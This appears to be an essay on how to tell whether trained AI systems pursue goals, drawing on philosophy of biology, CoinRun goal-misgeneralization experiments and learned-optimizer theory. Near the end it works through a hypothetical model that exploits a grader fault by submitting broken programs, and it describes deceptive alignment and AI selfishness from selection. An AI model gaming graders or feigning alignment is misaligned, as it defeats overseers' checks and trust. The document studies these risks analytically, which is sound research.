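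Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons, then asked whether its path looked more like an agent's or a device's. A device follows a table that gives its next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With 24 such combinations and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. An agent heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with occasional errors.

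Starting from even odds, they used Bayes' rule:

P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

*A* is the probability of the observed moves, averaged over the agent descriptions, and *D* is the same average over the device descriptions. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made its moves more than 200 million times as probable as the agent descriptions did. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. For 100 random moves, the method gave a 92 percent probability that the triangle was a device, although neither kind of description fit the moves well.

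In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The agent descriptions fit these moves far better than the device descriptions if the researchers allowed agents to change goals, and far worse if they didn't. The moves were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from that assumption.

The researchers also chose the four possible goals. If they had allowed any goal at all, "make exactly these moves" would have fit every path. A penalty for complicated goals can prevent this, but someone has to choose its size. Orseau and colleagues note that if the method also penalizes devices for the computing time they need, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty on goals to compensate. The grid experiments also treat every departure from a shortest route as a random error, even though some departures come from false beliefs,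 as when someone walks to a shop without knowing it closed yesterday.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. This test doesn't compare predictions, and more than one interpretation may pass it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether experiments can, even in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

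### How much depends on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They criticize a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, who count a decision as directed at an outcome to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming it is the best way to get that outcome. For example, a mouse in a maze may be looking for cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, all routes are equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. If there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. If two mice are competing, one that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell.

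Rajcic and Søgaard think such a measure describes how well a system fits the observer's model, and that several interpretations can be valid if each predicts well in its own context. They also doubt that looking inside the system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers could not predict from the weights which task a network had learned. This result is weak evidence that goals leave no trace in the weights, because the weights determine everything the network does. Someone could probably identify the task by running the network on a few examples.

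Experiments can also answer many of the questions about the mouse. An experimenter can swap the cheese for a different piece, or feed the mouse first, and see which proposed goal still predicts its behavior. The observer chooses which goals to compare and which situations to include, but the mouse's behavior determines which goal predicts best.

### Stating the range of cases

For a trained network, the competing descriptions are often "it aims at low loss" and "it runs habits that lowered the loss". If training went well, both predict low-loss outputs on the training inputs, and if they assign the same probability to each of those outputs, a million training examples won't change the odds between them. But if one assigns a probability of 0.9 to what the network does on a new input and the other assigns 0.1, three independent cases like this shift the odds by a factor of 729. So we have to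 say which cases we mean when we claim that one description predicts best.

A language model faces a case of this kind when it starts writing its own text, because its words then affect what it has to predict next, which they never did in pre-training. If it aimed at low loss over the whole text, it could make prediction easy by repeating one word. If it only had a habit of producing probable continuations, we would expect mostly ordinary prose. But repetition would not prove that it had that aim, because copying earlier words is often a good way to predict text and may itself be a habit. Unless we name the habits in advance, we can make "habits that lowered the loss" fit almost any behavior.

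We can protect a claim about aims just as easily by adding a false belief. In Go, White receives bonus points because Black moves first. Suppose engineers train a network with a bonus of 7.5 points and show it only the stones. Tournament organizers then raise the bonus to 20.5. Playing Black, the network makes safe moves that would have won narrowly under the old rule, and loses. We could say it wants to win but believes the bonus is still 7.5. However, no input could correct this belief, so attributing it to the network adds nothing to our predictions. If another network received the bonus as an input and took more risks when the bonus rose, we would predict its moves better by saying it wanted to win.

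People who hold the fourth view, whom philosophers call interpretivists, can accept all this. They can reply that the intentional stance was always meant to predict what a system would do in other circumstances, as well as to describe what it has done. If two descriptions make different predictions for new inputs, we can choose between them by seeing what the system does with those inputs. Interpretivists see nothing left to disagree about when the descriptions match on every input that could arise. They can also accept that an aim holds only over a certain range, as a map is accurate only at a certain scale. For example, a network might aim to win at Go under the usual rules.

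This is a reasonable account of what an aim is, but it doesn't establish which description will predict best on inputs the system hasn't yet received. To judge that in advance, we need evidence from experiments in similar conditions, from the training history or from the system's present mechanism, which determines the aim on the third view. We can't use the training history to choose between descriptions that made the same predictions throughout training, but we can use it to identify situations that resemble those in training, where the wrong description is less likely to give a wrong prediction.

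## Which property did training select for?

If a network's loss fell steadily throughout training, something about the network must have caused the fall. Loss is a measure of selection, so low loss is not the property that training selected for, even though every update pushed toward it. Fitness is likewise a measure of natural selection, though biologists are tempted to say that natural selection selects for it.

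### What a fitness number measures

In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light color, which is influenced by a gene with a light version and a dark one. Of his 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds all 36 moths with two light copies, along with 36 of the mixed moths and 8 of those with two dark copies that also look light enough. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The original moths had 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the light version has a fitness of 5,400/120 = 45 and the dark version 2,600/80 = 32.5.

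These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favored one version over the other. He was choosing light moths, and that gave the light version its higher fitness. It would be odd to say that he was selecting for fitness, because the dark version would have had the higher fitness if he had preferred dark moths. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing.

*Concepts of Fitness and Selection* supports this reading more generally. It argues that, on each of four definitions, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. *Fitness as a Function* adds that reproductive success depends on an organism's capacities and its environment together. A dark wing, for example, has no fitness of its own, because it helped moths hide from birds in sooty English cities but exposed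 them when the air was clean.

Loss also measures how much a trait helps without identifying the trait. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". It gives "are" a probability of 0.5 if it ignores the plural subject and 0.8 if it keeps track of it. When the next word is "are", keeping track of the subject lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.22. The difference of 0.47 measures how much this trait helps on this example. In a language where verbs didn't agree with their subjects, the same trait would be useless. Similarly, reward in the policy-gradient rule scales the weight change for an action but doesn't describe what was good about the action.

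One objection is that selection can favor broad traits as well as narrow ones. When a cold region warms up, selection switches from favoring thick fur to favoring thin fur. But it would have favored the rule "grow thick fur in the cold and thin fur in the heat" all along. If we add every other condition an animal might meet, we eventually get the rule "do whatever leaves the most descendants here", which selection would favor everywhere. Similarly, training would always favor a disposition to produce whatever output has the lowest loss, if a network had one.

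I think this objection is correct, but it still doesn't let us infer from falling loss that a network seeks low loss. Loss would also fall if training had strengthened thousands of narrow habits, such as keeping track of plural subjects, and we can't tell from the loss curve which of these happened.

### Does a constant criterion help?

Sotala draws the optimistic conclusion that trained AI systems should be much more likely than organisms to do what they were selected to do. He thinks evolution keeps changing what it selects for, sometimes to the exact opposite. For example, some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects them from it. Once only protected bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favors bacteria that don't make it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, after which making both becomes an advantage again.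 By contrast, someone training a network to classify pictures would keep the criterion constant.

However, the traits that training selects for can change even when the scoring rule doesn't. Early in training, a language model can lower its loss by learning which words are common. After that, further improvement has to come from something else, such as grammar or facts. Each update also depends on the examples in the current batch. Sotala's own argument about fitness applies here, because a constant loss function fixes the measure but not which traits it will favor.

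He also argues that people still pursue what evolution selected them to pursue, including sex, having children and caring for them. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* stresses instead that people regularly trade genetic fitness off against other values. The two claims are compatible, because someone can pursue things that used to promote fitness without pursuing fitness itself.

A sperm donor can have dozens of children with little effort, yet very few men donate. This is good evidence that most men don't aim at fitness. Sotala can reply that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favored donating to one. That is true, but the rarity of donation also suggests that "wanting children" is too broad a description of what selection produced. Many men apparently want to raise children rather than just have descendants. These outcomes usually went together for our ancestors, but sperm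 banks let men have children without raising them.

### Flies and small dark things

Jerry Fodor argued that this kind of overlap creates a problem for any theory that relies on selection. In his example, retold by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog feeds itself by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Suppose that flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's environment. If snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors survive, then so did snapping at small, dark, moving things. The history of selection seems to give no reason to say that the frog's visual system is for detecting one and not the other. But if the frog snaps at a dark pellet thrown past it, we need to know which description is right to say whether it has made a mistake.

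Elliott Sober's reply is to ask which property made the causal difference, as the heart's pumping did and its thumping didn't.

For the frog, this test picks out two properties. Snapping at small, dark, moving things would not have fed the frog's ancestors if those things had been pellets, and the frogs would not have snapped at the flies if the flies had been large and pale. The insects' appearance triggered the snap, and their food value made it useful. Unlike the heart's thump, both properties made a causal difference, so we also have to say which causal role we are asking about.

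Karen Neander chose the property that triggers the response. A normal frog's visual system does not respond to nutritional value, so selection could not have favored it for doing so. On her account, the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. This raises the worry that the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet, but her account still allows some mistakes. For example, a frog with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor fly-like.

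Ruth Millikan instead starts from the system that uses the visual state, here the mechanism that makes the frog snap. That mechanism persisted because it provided food, which it could do only if food was present when the visual state occurred. The state therefore represents frog food, and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Nicholas Agar would include both properties, so that the state represents small, dark, moving frog food.

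Paul Pietroski's invented example shows how much these answers can differ. Creatures called kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. These kimu enjoy the state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory apparently implies that the brain state represents a place without snorfs, because climbing helped the kimu by keeping them away from snorfs. Neander's theory implies that it represents red.

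If someone planted red flowers in the valley, I would expect some kimu to stay there and get eaten. Neander's answer is more useful for predicting this, and Millikan's for explaining why the mutation spread. The two theories compete as accounts of what the state represents, but anyone studying a trained network may need both kinds of answer.

Neander's principle that nothing can be selected for a sensitivity it never had also applies to networks. If a policy's inputs never contained information about coins, training could not have selected it for responding to coins. But if the inputs showed both a coin and a wall, the policy might have responded to either or to both. We would have to examine the policy to find out, because a list of its actions and rewards doesn't show which.

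### A policy with two cues

A small calculation shows how training can favor one cue even when the reward doesn't. Suppose a policy can move left or right, and the log-odds of moving right are

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of moving right to the probability of moving left. The input x₁ is 1 when a coin is on the right, and x₂ is 3 when a wall is on the right. In training, the coin and the wall are always on the right, and moving right earns a reward of 1 because it reaches the coin.

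Both weights start at zero, so the policy moves right half the time. After a rewarded move to the right, the policy-gradient rule changes each weight by

step size × reward × (1 − probability of moving right) × input

With a step size of 0.1, the coin's weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and the wall's weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15. Multiplying by the inputs again shows that the coin now contributes 0.05 to the log-odds and the wall 0.45.

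Longer training doesn't correct this imbalance, because every rewarded move changes the weights in the same proportion. When the policy moves right 99 percent of the time, the log-odds of moving right are about 4.6, of which the wall contributes 4.14 and the coin 0.46. If we then put the coin on the left, x₁ becomes −1 and the log-odds fall only to 3.68. The policy still moves right, away from the coin, about 97.5 percent of the time.

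The reward depended entirely on the coin, but the update treated the coin and the wall the same way. The wall gained more influence only because its signal was larger. If an engineer had recorded the wall as 1/3 instead of 3, the coin would have contributed nine times as much as the wall. That policy could also have learned to move right 99 percent of the time in training, but when the cues separated, it would have followed the coin to the left about 97.5 percent of the time. Two policies can therefore behave and score the same in training but do opposite things when the cues separate.

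As in the lever example, Sober's causal test gives different results for the scoring program and the policy. Moving right earned reward because of the coin, but in the original version, a tendency to move toward walls caused most of the rewarded moves.

### CoinRun

A well-known experiment found the same pattern in a neural network that learned from the pixels of a video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well trained agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin gives the only reward. A level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or runs out of time.

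In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many such levels, always with the coin next to the wall at the right end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

The researchers called this "goal misgeneralization" because an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They contrasted it with a loss of ability, as when an agent gets stuck or wanders. To make the distinction precise, they used the agent-and-device comparison that Orseau and colleagues developed for moving triangles. In a small grid, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of being an agent, compared with about 7 percent for one that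 behaved randomly outside a memorized route. They did not calculate this for CoinRun because the method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

We can reasonably say that the CoinRun agents aimed to get farther right, at least within the game. They used different jumps for different obstacles, so their behavior changed when a different action would take them farther. But an agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time.

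The agents' critic, the component that predicts future reward, had learned to value being near the wall. It gave much higher values to situations at the end of a level than to earlier ones, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. When the wall was permeable, the critic gave its highest value just before the agent passed through. The policy had learned to move right rather than to stop at the wall or return to it, even though the critic's output helps to train the policy. The two components trained together on the same levels, so even with a complete list of those levels and rewards, we could not tell what "the network" had learned to pursue.

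In training, the moves that were strengthened went both right and toward the coin, so either behavior in the tests would have been consistent with training. Some people see the agents' continued movement to the right as consistency rather than failure, which is a fair reply to anyone who finds the behavior mysterious. But that description would also have fit agents that followed the coin, so it can't explain why these agents moved right instead.

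The result also counts against Sotala's optimism. The training criterion never changed and was exactly what the designers wanted, but the agents still learned to pursue something else.

### Breaking the link between the coin and the right

When the researchers moved the coin to a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the tests. Moving it in more levels reduced the misses further.

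The policy with two cues suggests why a few exceptions can have such a large effect. Once it moves right 99 percent of the time in ordinary levels, another rewarded move to the right raises the wall's weight by only 0.003, because the policy was already almost certain to make that move. If the coin is on the left and the policy happens to move left and get it, the wall's weight falls by about 0.29, roughly a hundred times as much, because that move was unlikely. At first, the policy would succeed in only about one in 40 of these levels, so the change might still take a while. CoinRun agents use a more complicated network and update rule, so this is only a partial explanation.

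In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and got the same basic result. They also trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each level. In tests, this agent could find coins anywhere in a level, even far from where they had appeared in training. Modest variation in the coin's placement was enough to make the coin a better guide than position.

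An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident while running through a level, so missing the coin is an imperfect measure of ignoring it. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than that estimate, so the coin may have had a weak influence on them, as it did on the policy with two cues.

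Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) checked this in *CoinRun* with a different baseline, which switched at random between moving right, up-right and down-right. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of the test levels. A standard trained agent got it in 59.13 percent, and the researchers suggest that the small difference came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, which is hard to explain if the coin had much influence on its behavior.

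The same researchers then tried to correct the problem with ACE, their proprietary algorithm. ACE used images from 50 of the new levels, without any rewards from them, to produce two hypotheses about whether the original reward had been for getting the coin or for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then look at an image for each hypothesis and choose the correct one. After more training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels. Another version, which pursued both goals equally without a person choosing between them, got it in 65.42 percent.

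Armstrong and colleagues describe this as solving the CoinRun challenge, which seems too strong because the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method is also proprietary, so outsiders can't fully examine it. More interestingly, the algorithm needed a person to choose between the hypotheses, because the original rewards fit both equally well. The algorithm could detect from images of new levels that the two hypotheses no longer agreed, but not which one the designers had meant.

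### When the record runs out

Training records can rule out some explanations. If an agent reliably gets coins on both sides of a level, a habit of moving right can't explain its score. The agent must respond to something that distinguishes those cases, but that could be the coin's color, its shape or the way it moves on the screen. To rule out each of these, training would need levels where those features didn't always appear together.

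Even when the training record separates two properties, a network can keep relying on the one that predicts reward less well. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go there and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a larger region around the corner. Going to the corner no longer guaranteed finding it, but the agents still relied on location until the region became quite large. Following the cheese earned more reward, but not enough to overcome whatever made location easier to learn.

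In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location was no longer a clue. The agent could succeed by looking for something yellow or for a line. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Color and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the preference for color must have come from something else.

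A network and its training method tend to learn some patterns rather than others, and researchers call these tendencies inductive biases. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor proxies that use simpler features, or that give more frequent signs of progress, than the intended goal does. For example, they trained agents to open chests with keys, rewarding them only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

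The result also depends on what the network has already learned. Suppose the reward, update rule and new training levels stayed the same, but the policy with two cues started the new task with a coin weight of 2 from earlier training. It would again learn to move right 99 percent of the time, but the coin would contribute about 2.26 to the log-odds and the wall about 2.34. With the coin on the left, the two would nearly cancel, and the policy would move right only about 52 percent of the time.

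We therefore can't predict how such a policy will behave when the cues no longer appear together unless we know something about both the network before training and the training itself. But these tendencies may still be predictable. Langosco and colleagues found that the behavior in each of their experiments was consistent when they repeated training from different random starting points. An engineer who wants to know whether a new network will follow color or shape can train several similar networks on the same ambiguous task, then test them on cases where color and shape no longer go together.

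## When selecting for an outcome favors systems that aim at it

A network that goes for anything yellow has learned to follow a cue. Training could instead produce a network that works out how to bring about the outcome and does so, whichever cues are present. That network would aim at the outcome, and selecting for the outcome might make such networks more likely. Philosophers have asked a similar question about animals, some of which seem to plan while others manage with fixed responses.

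### What planning adds

In *Human Minds*, Papineau imagines a primate with two innate dispositions. It shakes apple trees when it is hungry, and it throws any apples within reach when a predator threatens it. If a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground, the primate won't shake a tree, because only hunger triggers shaking. In a sense it has the information that shaking produces apples and that thrown apples repel predators, but it can't combine these two facts.

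Natural selection could add a disposition to shake trees at the sight of a predator, but only if some ancestors had happened to do so and benefited. Learning from reward has a similar limit, since a primate would have to shake a tree under threat before it could learn that this helps. An animal that can combine facts could work out that shaking the tree would help, even if neither it nor its ancestors had ever tried it. Twenty such facts form 380 ordered pairs, and an animal that can't combine them would need a separate disposition for each useful pair.

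Papineau at first supposed that only humans could do something new for the sake of a result, but Pavlov's dogs changed his mind. A dog that has often heard a bell before its meals will approach its food when the bell rings, even though neither the dog nor its ancestors ever gained anything by approaching at a bell. The bell activates the same state as the sight of food, so the dog doesn't need a plan. Papineau considered several stricter versions of his claim and concluded that some animal was a counterexample to each. In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* (2001), he had proposed that humans can learn a new method by observation, whereas other animals have to try it.

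New behavior is weak evidence of planning. Camp and Shupe, in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, describe a rhesus monkey that opens coconuts by carrying them to a concrete dock and tossing them in a distinctive way. Only this monkey in a troop of about 1,000 can do it, so the trick is probably not innate. But the monkey may have dropped a coconut there by accident and repeated what worked. A better test would be to move the monkey to a place with a flat rock but no dock and see what it does with its first coconut.

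A planner also needs information that isn't tied to a single response, which the philosopher Kim Sterelny calls decoupled representation. Frogs seem to lack it. Papineau (2004) notes in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* that a frog uses different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats. An animal with decoupled representation might recognize a fruit tree and then climb it when hungry or lie in its shade when hot.

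Sterelny's main criterion for decoupling is that a state can lead to many different responses. But a monkey that reacts differently to near and distant eagles may have a separate state for each. Papineau suggests checking instead whether the response depends on what the animal wants. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food when a bell rings. If it still presses when it isn't hungry, it has probably learned only to connect the bell with pressing. If it stops, it has also learned that pressing gets it food.

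Language models can pass a version of this test. A model may use the same fact about a city to recommend a hotel or to plot a crime novel. But the purpose in each case comes from the prompt, so this flexibility doesn't show that training gave the model an aim of its own.

### When planning pays

Sterelny thinks simple links from cue to response work well in what he calls transparent environments, where an animal can directly detect what matters to it. In other environments, according to Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire*, Sterelny thinks selection can favor decoupled representations. He considers single cues especially unreliable in hostile environments, according to Metapsychology's review of *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*. Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in Times Higher Education, claims more broadly that a basic set of mental tools has the function of helping agents deal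 with environmental complexity.

Cameron Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), calculate when it pays to use information at all. Their example is a jellyfish that can either flee all the time or use touch to detect predators. In simplified notation, touch is worth having if

G(1 − p) · P(stay | safe) − Lp · P(stay | predator) > C

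Here *p* is the probability that a predator is present, G is what the jellyfish saves by staying put when it is safe, L is what it loses by staying put when it isn't, and C is what it gives up to have sense organs.

Suppose predators are present 10 percent of the time, G is 1 and L is 15. A jellyfish that stays put in 80 percent of safe cases and misses 20 percent of predators gains 0.72 and loses 0.30, so touch is worth having if its upkeep is less than 0.42. If L rises to 50, the loss becomes 1.00, and always fleeing is better even if touch needs no upkeep. But if the jellyfish responded to fainter touches, so that it stayed put in only 50 percent of safe cases but missed only 5 percent of predators, it would gain 0.45 and lose 0.25, and touch could be worthwhile again. This fits the researchers' finding that animals can benefit from unreliable senses if they respond in a way that favors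 avoiding the more harmful mistake.

The model leaves out planning, but we can weigh its benefits and drawbacks in the same way. Planning helps when different situations call for different actions, especially ones nobody has tried before. But wrong predictions make it less effective, and the computation takes time and energy. In a stable environment with reliable cues, a fixed response may work just as well and use much less of both.

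### Learned optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, made a parallel argument about trained networks. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through options, such as possible plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. They call a trained network that searches in this way a "mesa-optimizer", or learned optimizer. This idea is narrower than having an aim, because a network that has learned to switch levers after several failures may track reward without searching through anything.

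They expect varied tasks to favor learned optimizers, and they illustrate this with a simple model. Training has a fixed amount of optimization, P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. It can spend this on tuning responses to N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, or on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation arises. Building the procedure costs f(x). The total optimization applied to each situation is then

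(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(*x*) is *x*². With two situations, the best choice is *x* = 1, which gives each situation 50.5 bits, barely more than the 50 that tuning alone would provide. With 20 situations, the best choice is *x* = 10, which uses all of P and gives each situation 10 bits, twice what tuning alone would provide.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy. In practice, a habit such as tracking whether a subject is plural helps a language model with millions of sentences, so a long list of training tasks may contain far fewer distinct problems than it seems. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is hard to define and that their model makes many questionable simplifications.

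Like variety, a preference for compact solutions could favor search. The directions for one very long maze may take more space to write down than a program that can solve any maze. Training with this preference might therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze.

Other pressures work against search. A time limit favors responses worked out in advance during training. Gradient descent also changes a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place, even if that procedure would get the best score.

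Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, though they mention that Wang and colleagues had already claimed to have trained a network that implements its own optimization procedure. *Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* discusses GPT-3, which could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt although it was trained only to predict text. This suggests that a generic training task can produce quite general abilities, but it isn't clear that GPT-3 meets the definition of an optimizer.

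Changes in how developers train models have probably weakened two of the obstacles. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that networks would mostly rely on stored responses because developers used far more computation to train models than to run them. They also thought the ability to save intermediate results would favor search. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have more time to compute and a place to save intermediate results. But a chain of reasoning can consist of well-practiced steps, so its length doesn't show the model is searching.

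### Why the objective may differ

Even if training produces an optimizer, the optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. One reason is that when properties always occur together in training, objectives based on any of them succeed equally well. Hubinger and colleagues add that the mismatch can occur even when the training data distinguish the objectives. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The timing shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But a system that aims to press the button and one that aims to have the lamp on will both press as often as they can. Training doesn't favor either system because it evaluates what they do.

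Another reason is that pursuing a substitute can take less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Similarly, training can give a network aims that usually lead to reward, which leaves it more time to plan how to achieve them.

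Complex environments therefore make planning more useful, but they also contain more possible substitutes for the training objective and make it harder to work out what leads to it. Evidence that training favored planning can raise the probability that a network aims at something without raising the probability that it aims at reward by as much.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate much of this, though they warn that the analogy fails when examined closely. Early humans couldn't have discovered from their senses that they had genes, so caring about genes would have required an innate idea of them. A language model can already know about reward from its pre-training text, which makes aiming at reward easier for it than aiming at genetic fitness would have been for early humans. The argument that selection favors easier substitute goals is therefore weaker for such models, though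 working out what will earn reward in a particular case may still be difficult.

### Three candidates

Suppose a company trains a model to repair computer programs. A grader gives a reward of 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one. Consider three models that training might produce:

- One aims at reward and repairs programs because that earns it.
- One aims at the intended task, which is to produce working programs.
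- One has habits of editing that reliably produce working programs.

If all three are equally skilled and the grader never makes a mistake, each has an average reward of 1.00. We can't tell them apart by their scores, so we have to rely on the prior, which is how likely this network and training method were to produce each kind of model, leaving the scores aside.

Now suppose the grader has a fault that makes it reward broken programs and give nothing for working ones when the programs are in an old file format, as they are in 2 percent of episodes. The model that aims at reward deliberately submits broken programs in these episodes and still averages 1.00. The model that aims at the task and the model with ordinary habits keep submitting working programs and average 0.98. But a model with those ordinary habits plus a habit of breaking programs in the old format also averages 1.00.

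To see how this changes the probabilities, suppose the company breeds models, copying each in proportion to its reward. The population starts with 10 percent aiming at reward, 60 percent aiming at the task, 27 percent with ordinary habits and 3 percent with the extra habit.

| Kind of model | Average reward | Share at the start | Share after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at reward | 1.00 | 10% | 69% |
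| Aims at the task | 0.98 | 60% | 7% |
| Ordinary habits | 0.98 | 27% | 3% |
| Ordinary habits plus the exploit | 1.00 | 3% | 21% |

A model chosen at random from the final population would probably aim at reward. But the ratio of reward-aimers to habitual exploiters is still 10 to 3, as it was at the start, because both got full reward in every round. The fault provided evidence against an aim at the task but didn't help distinguish an aim at reward from a habit. If the starting ratio had been 3 to 10, most of the final population would have been habitual exploiters.

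Gradient descent changes one network instead of breeding many, so we can't use the table to estimate how likely gradient descent is to produce each kind of model. If training starts with the model that aims at the task, that model may never discover the exploit, like the trash robot that never tries its reward button. But if the update rule subtracts the average reward, training makes working programs in the old format less likely, and the model may start to submit broken ones in that format. The simplest change might be an exception for old files that leaves the model's other behavior as it was. A commenter in the discussion of *Optimisation* reported that a language model trained with an evolutionary method behaved differently from one trained by gradient descent, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the breeding calculation.

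Reward would be better evidence of an aim if the faults varied. Suppose the same 2 percent of episodes contained 50 different faults, equally common, each calling for a different response. A model with habits for 40 of them would average 0.996, while one that could work out how to exploit any fault would average 1.00. If engineers kept replacing old faults with new ones, habits learned for the old faults would become useless. A model that got full reward the first time it encountered each new fault would be hard to explain without supposing that it could work out what the grader would reward.

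Even then, we would have to check that the new faults were new to the model. A model might treat an unfamiliar fault as one it already knew, like the dog that treats a bell as a sign of food. The evidence would be stronger if the new faults looked different from the old ones and required actions that had not been rewarded before.

The model must also be able to detect a fault without losing too much reward by checking for it. If checking the grader took time and lowered the average reward by 0.03, the model that aims at reward would average 0.97. The model that aims at the task would then earn more on average, even though it loses the reward in every faulty episode. Larger or more frequent faults would justify more checking.

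So the inference that a system aims at the outcome it was trained on is strongest when simpler substitutes for aiming often fail, when they fail in new ways, and when the system has the resources to find out what will work. Training must also be able to produce a mechanism that does this. The same conditions apply to aiming at the intended task. If the grader were reliable but the programs kept needing unfamiliar repairs, success would be evidence against fixed habits, though it wouldn't show whether the model aimed at working programs or at reward.

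A system that understands its training might pursue the training objective as a means to a different objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call "deceptive alignment". Such a system could also average 1.00 in the example, even with new faults. It would aim at reward during training, but might stop once reward no longer served its other objective.

### Selection among models

Selection continues after training, when companies decide which models to sell, copy, modify or retire. If this process favors models that survive and spread, it might produce models that aim at survival. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine an argument of this kind by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

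Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive or reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause this difference. AI systems differ from one another, companies keep and copy some more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Since natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, Hendrycks expects AI systems to become selfish too. He thinks competition will push companies and governments to give their systems more autonomy and to adopt the most effective ones, even if they are deceptive or seek power.

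Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but say these are minimal. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Organisms mostly inherit traits from their parents and change by small steps, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system completely. Most importantly, people choose which AI systems to keep, with some idea of what they want.

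Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development with domestication. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold for both dogs and wolves, so we can't tell from those conditions alone whether selection will favor selfishness. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated systems are safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal machines.

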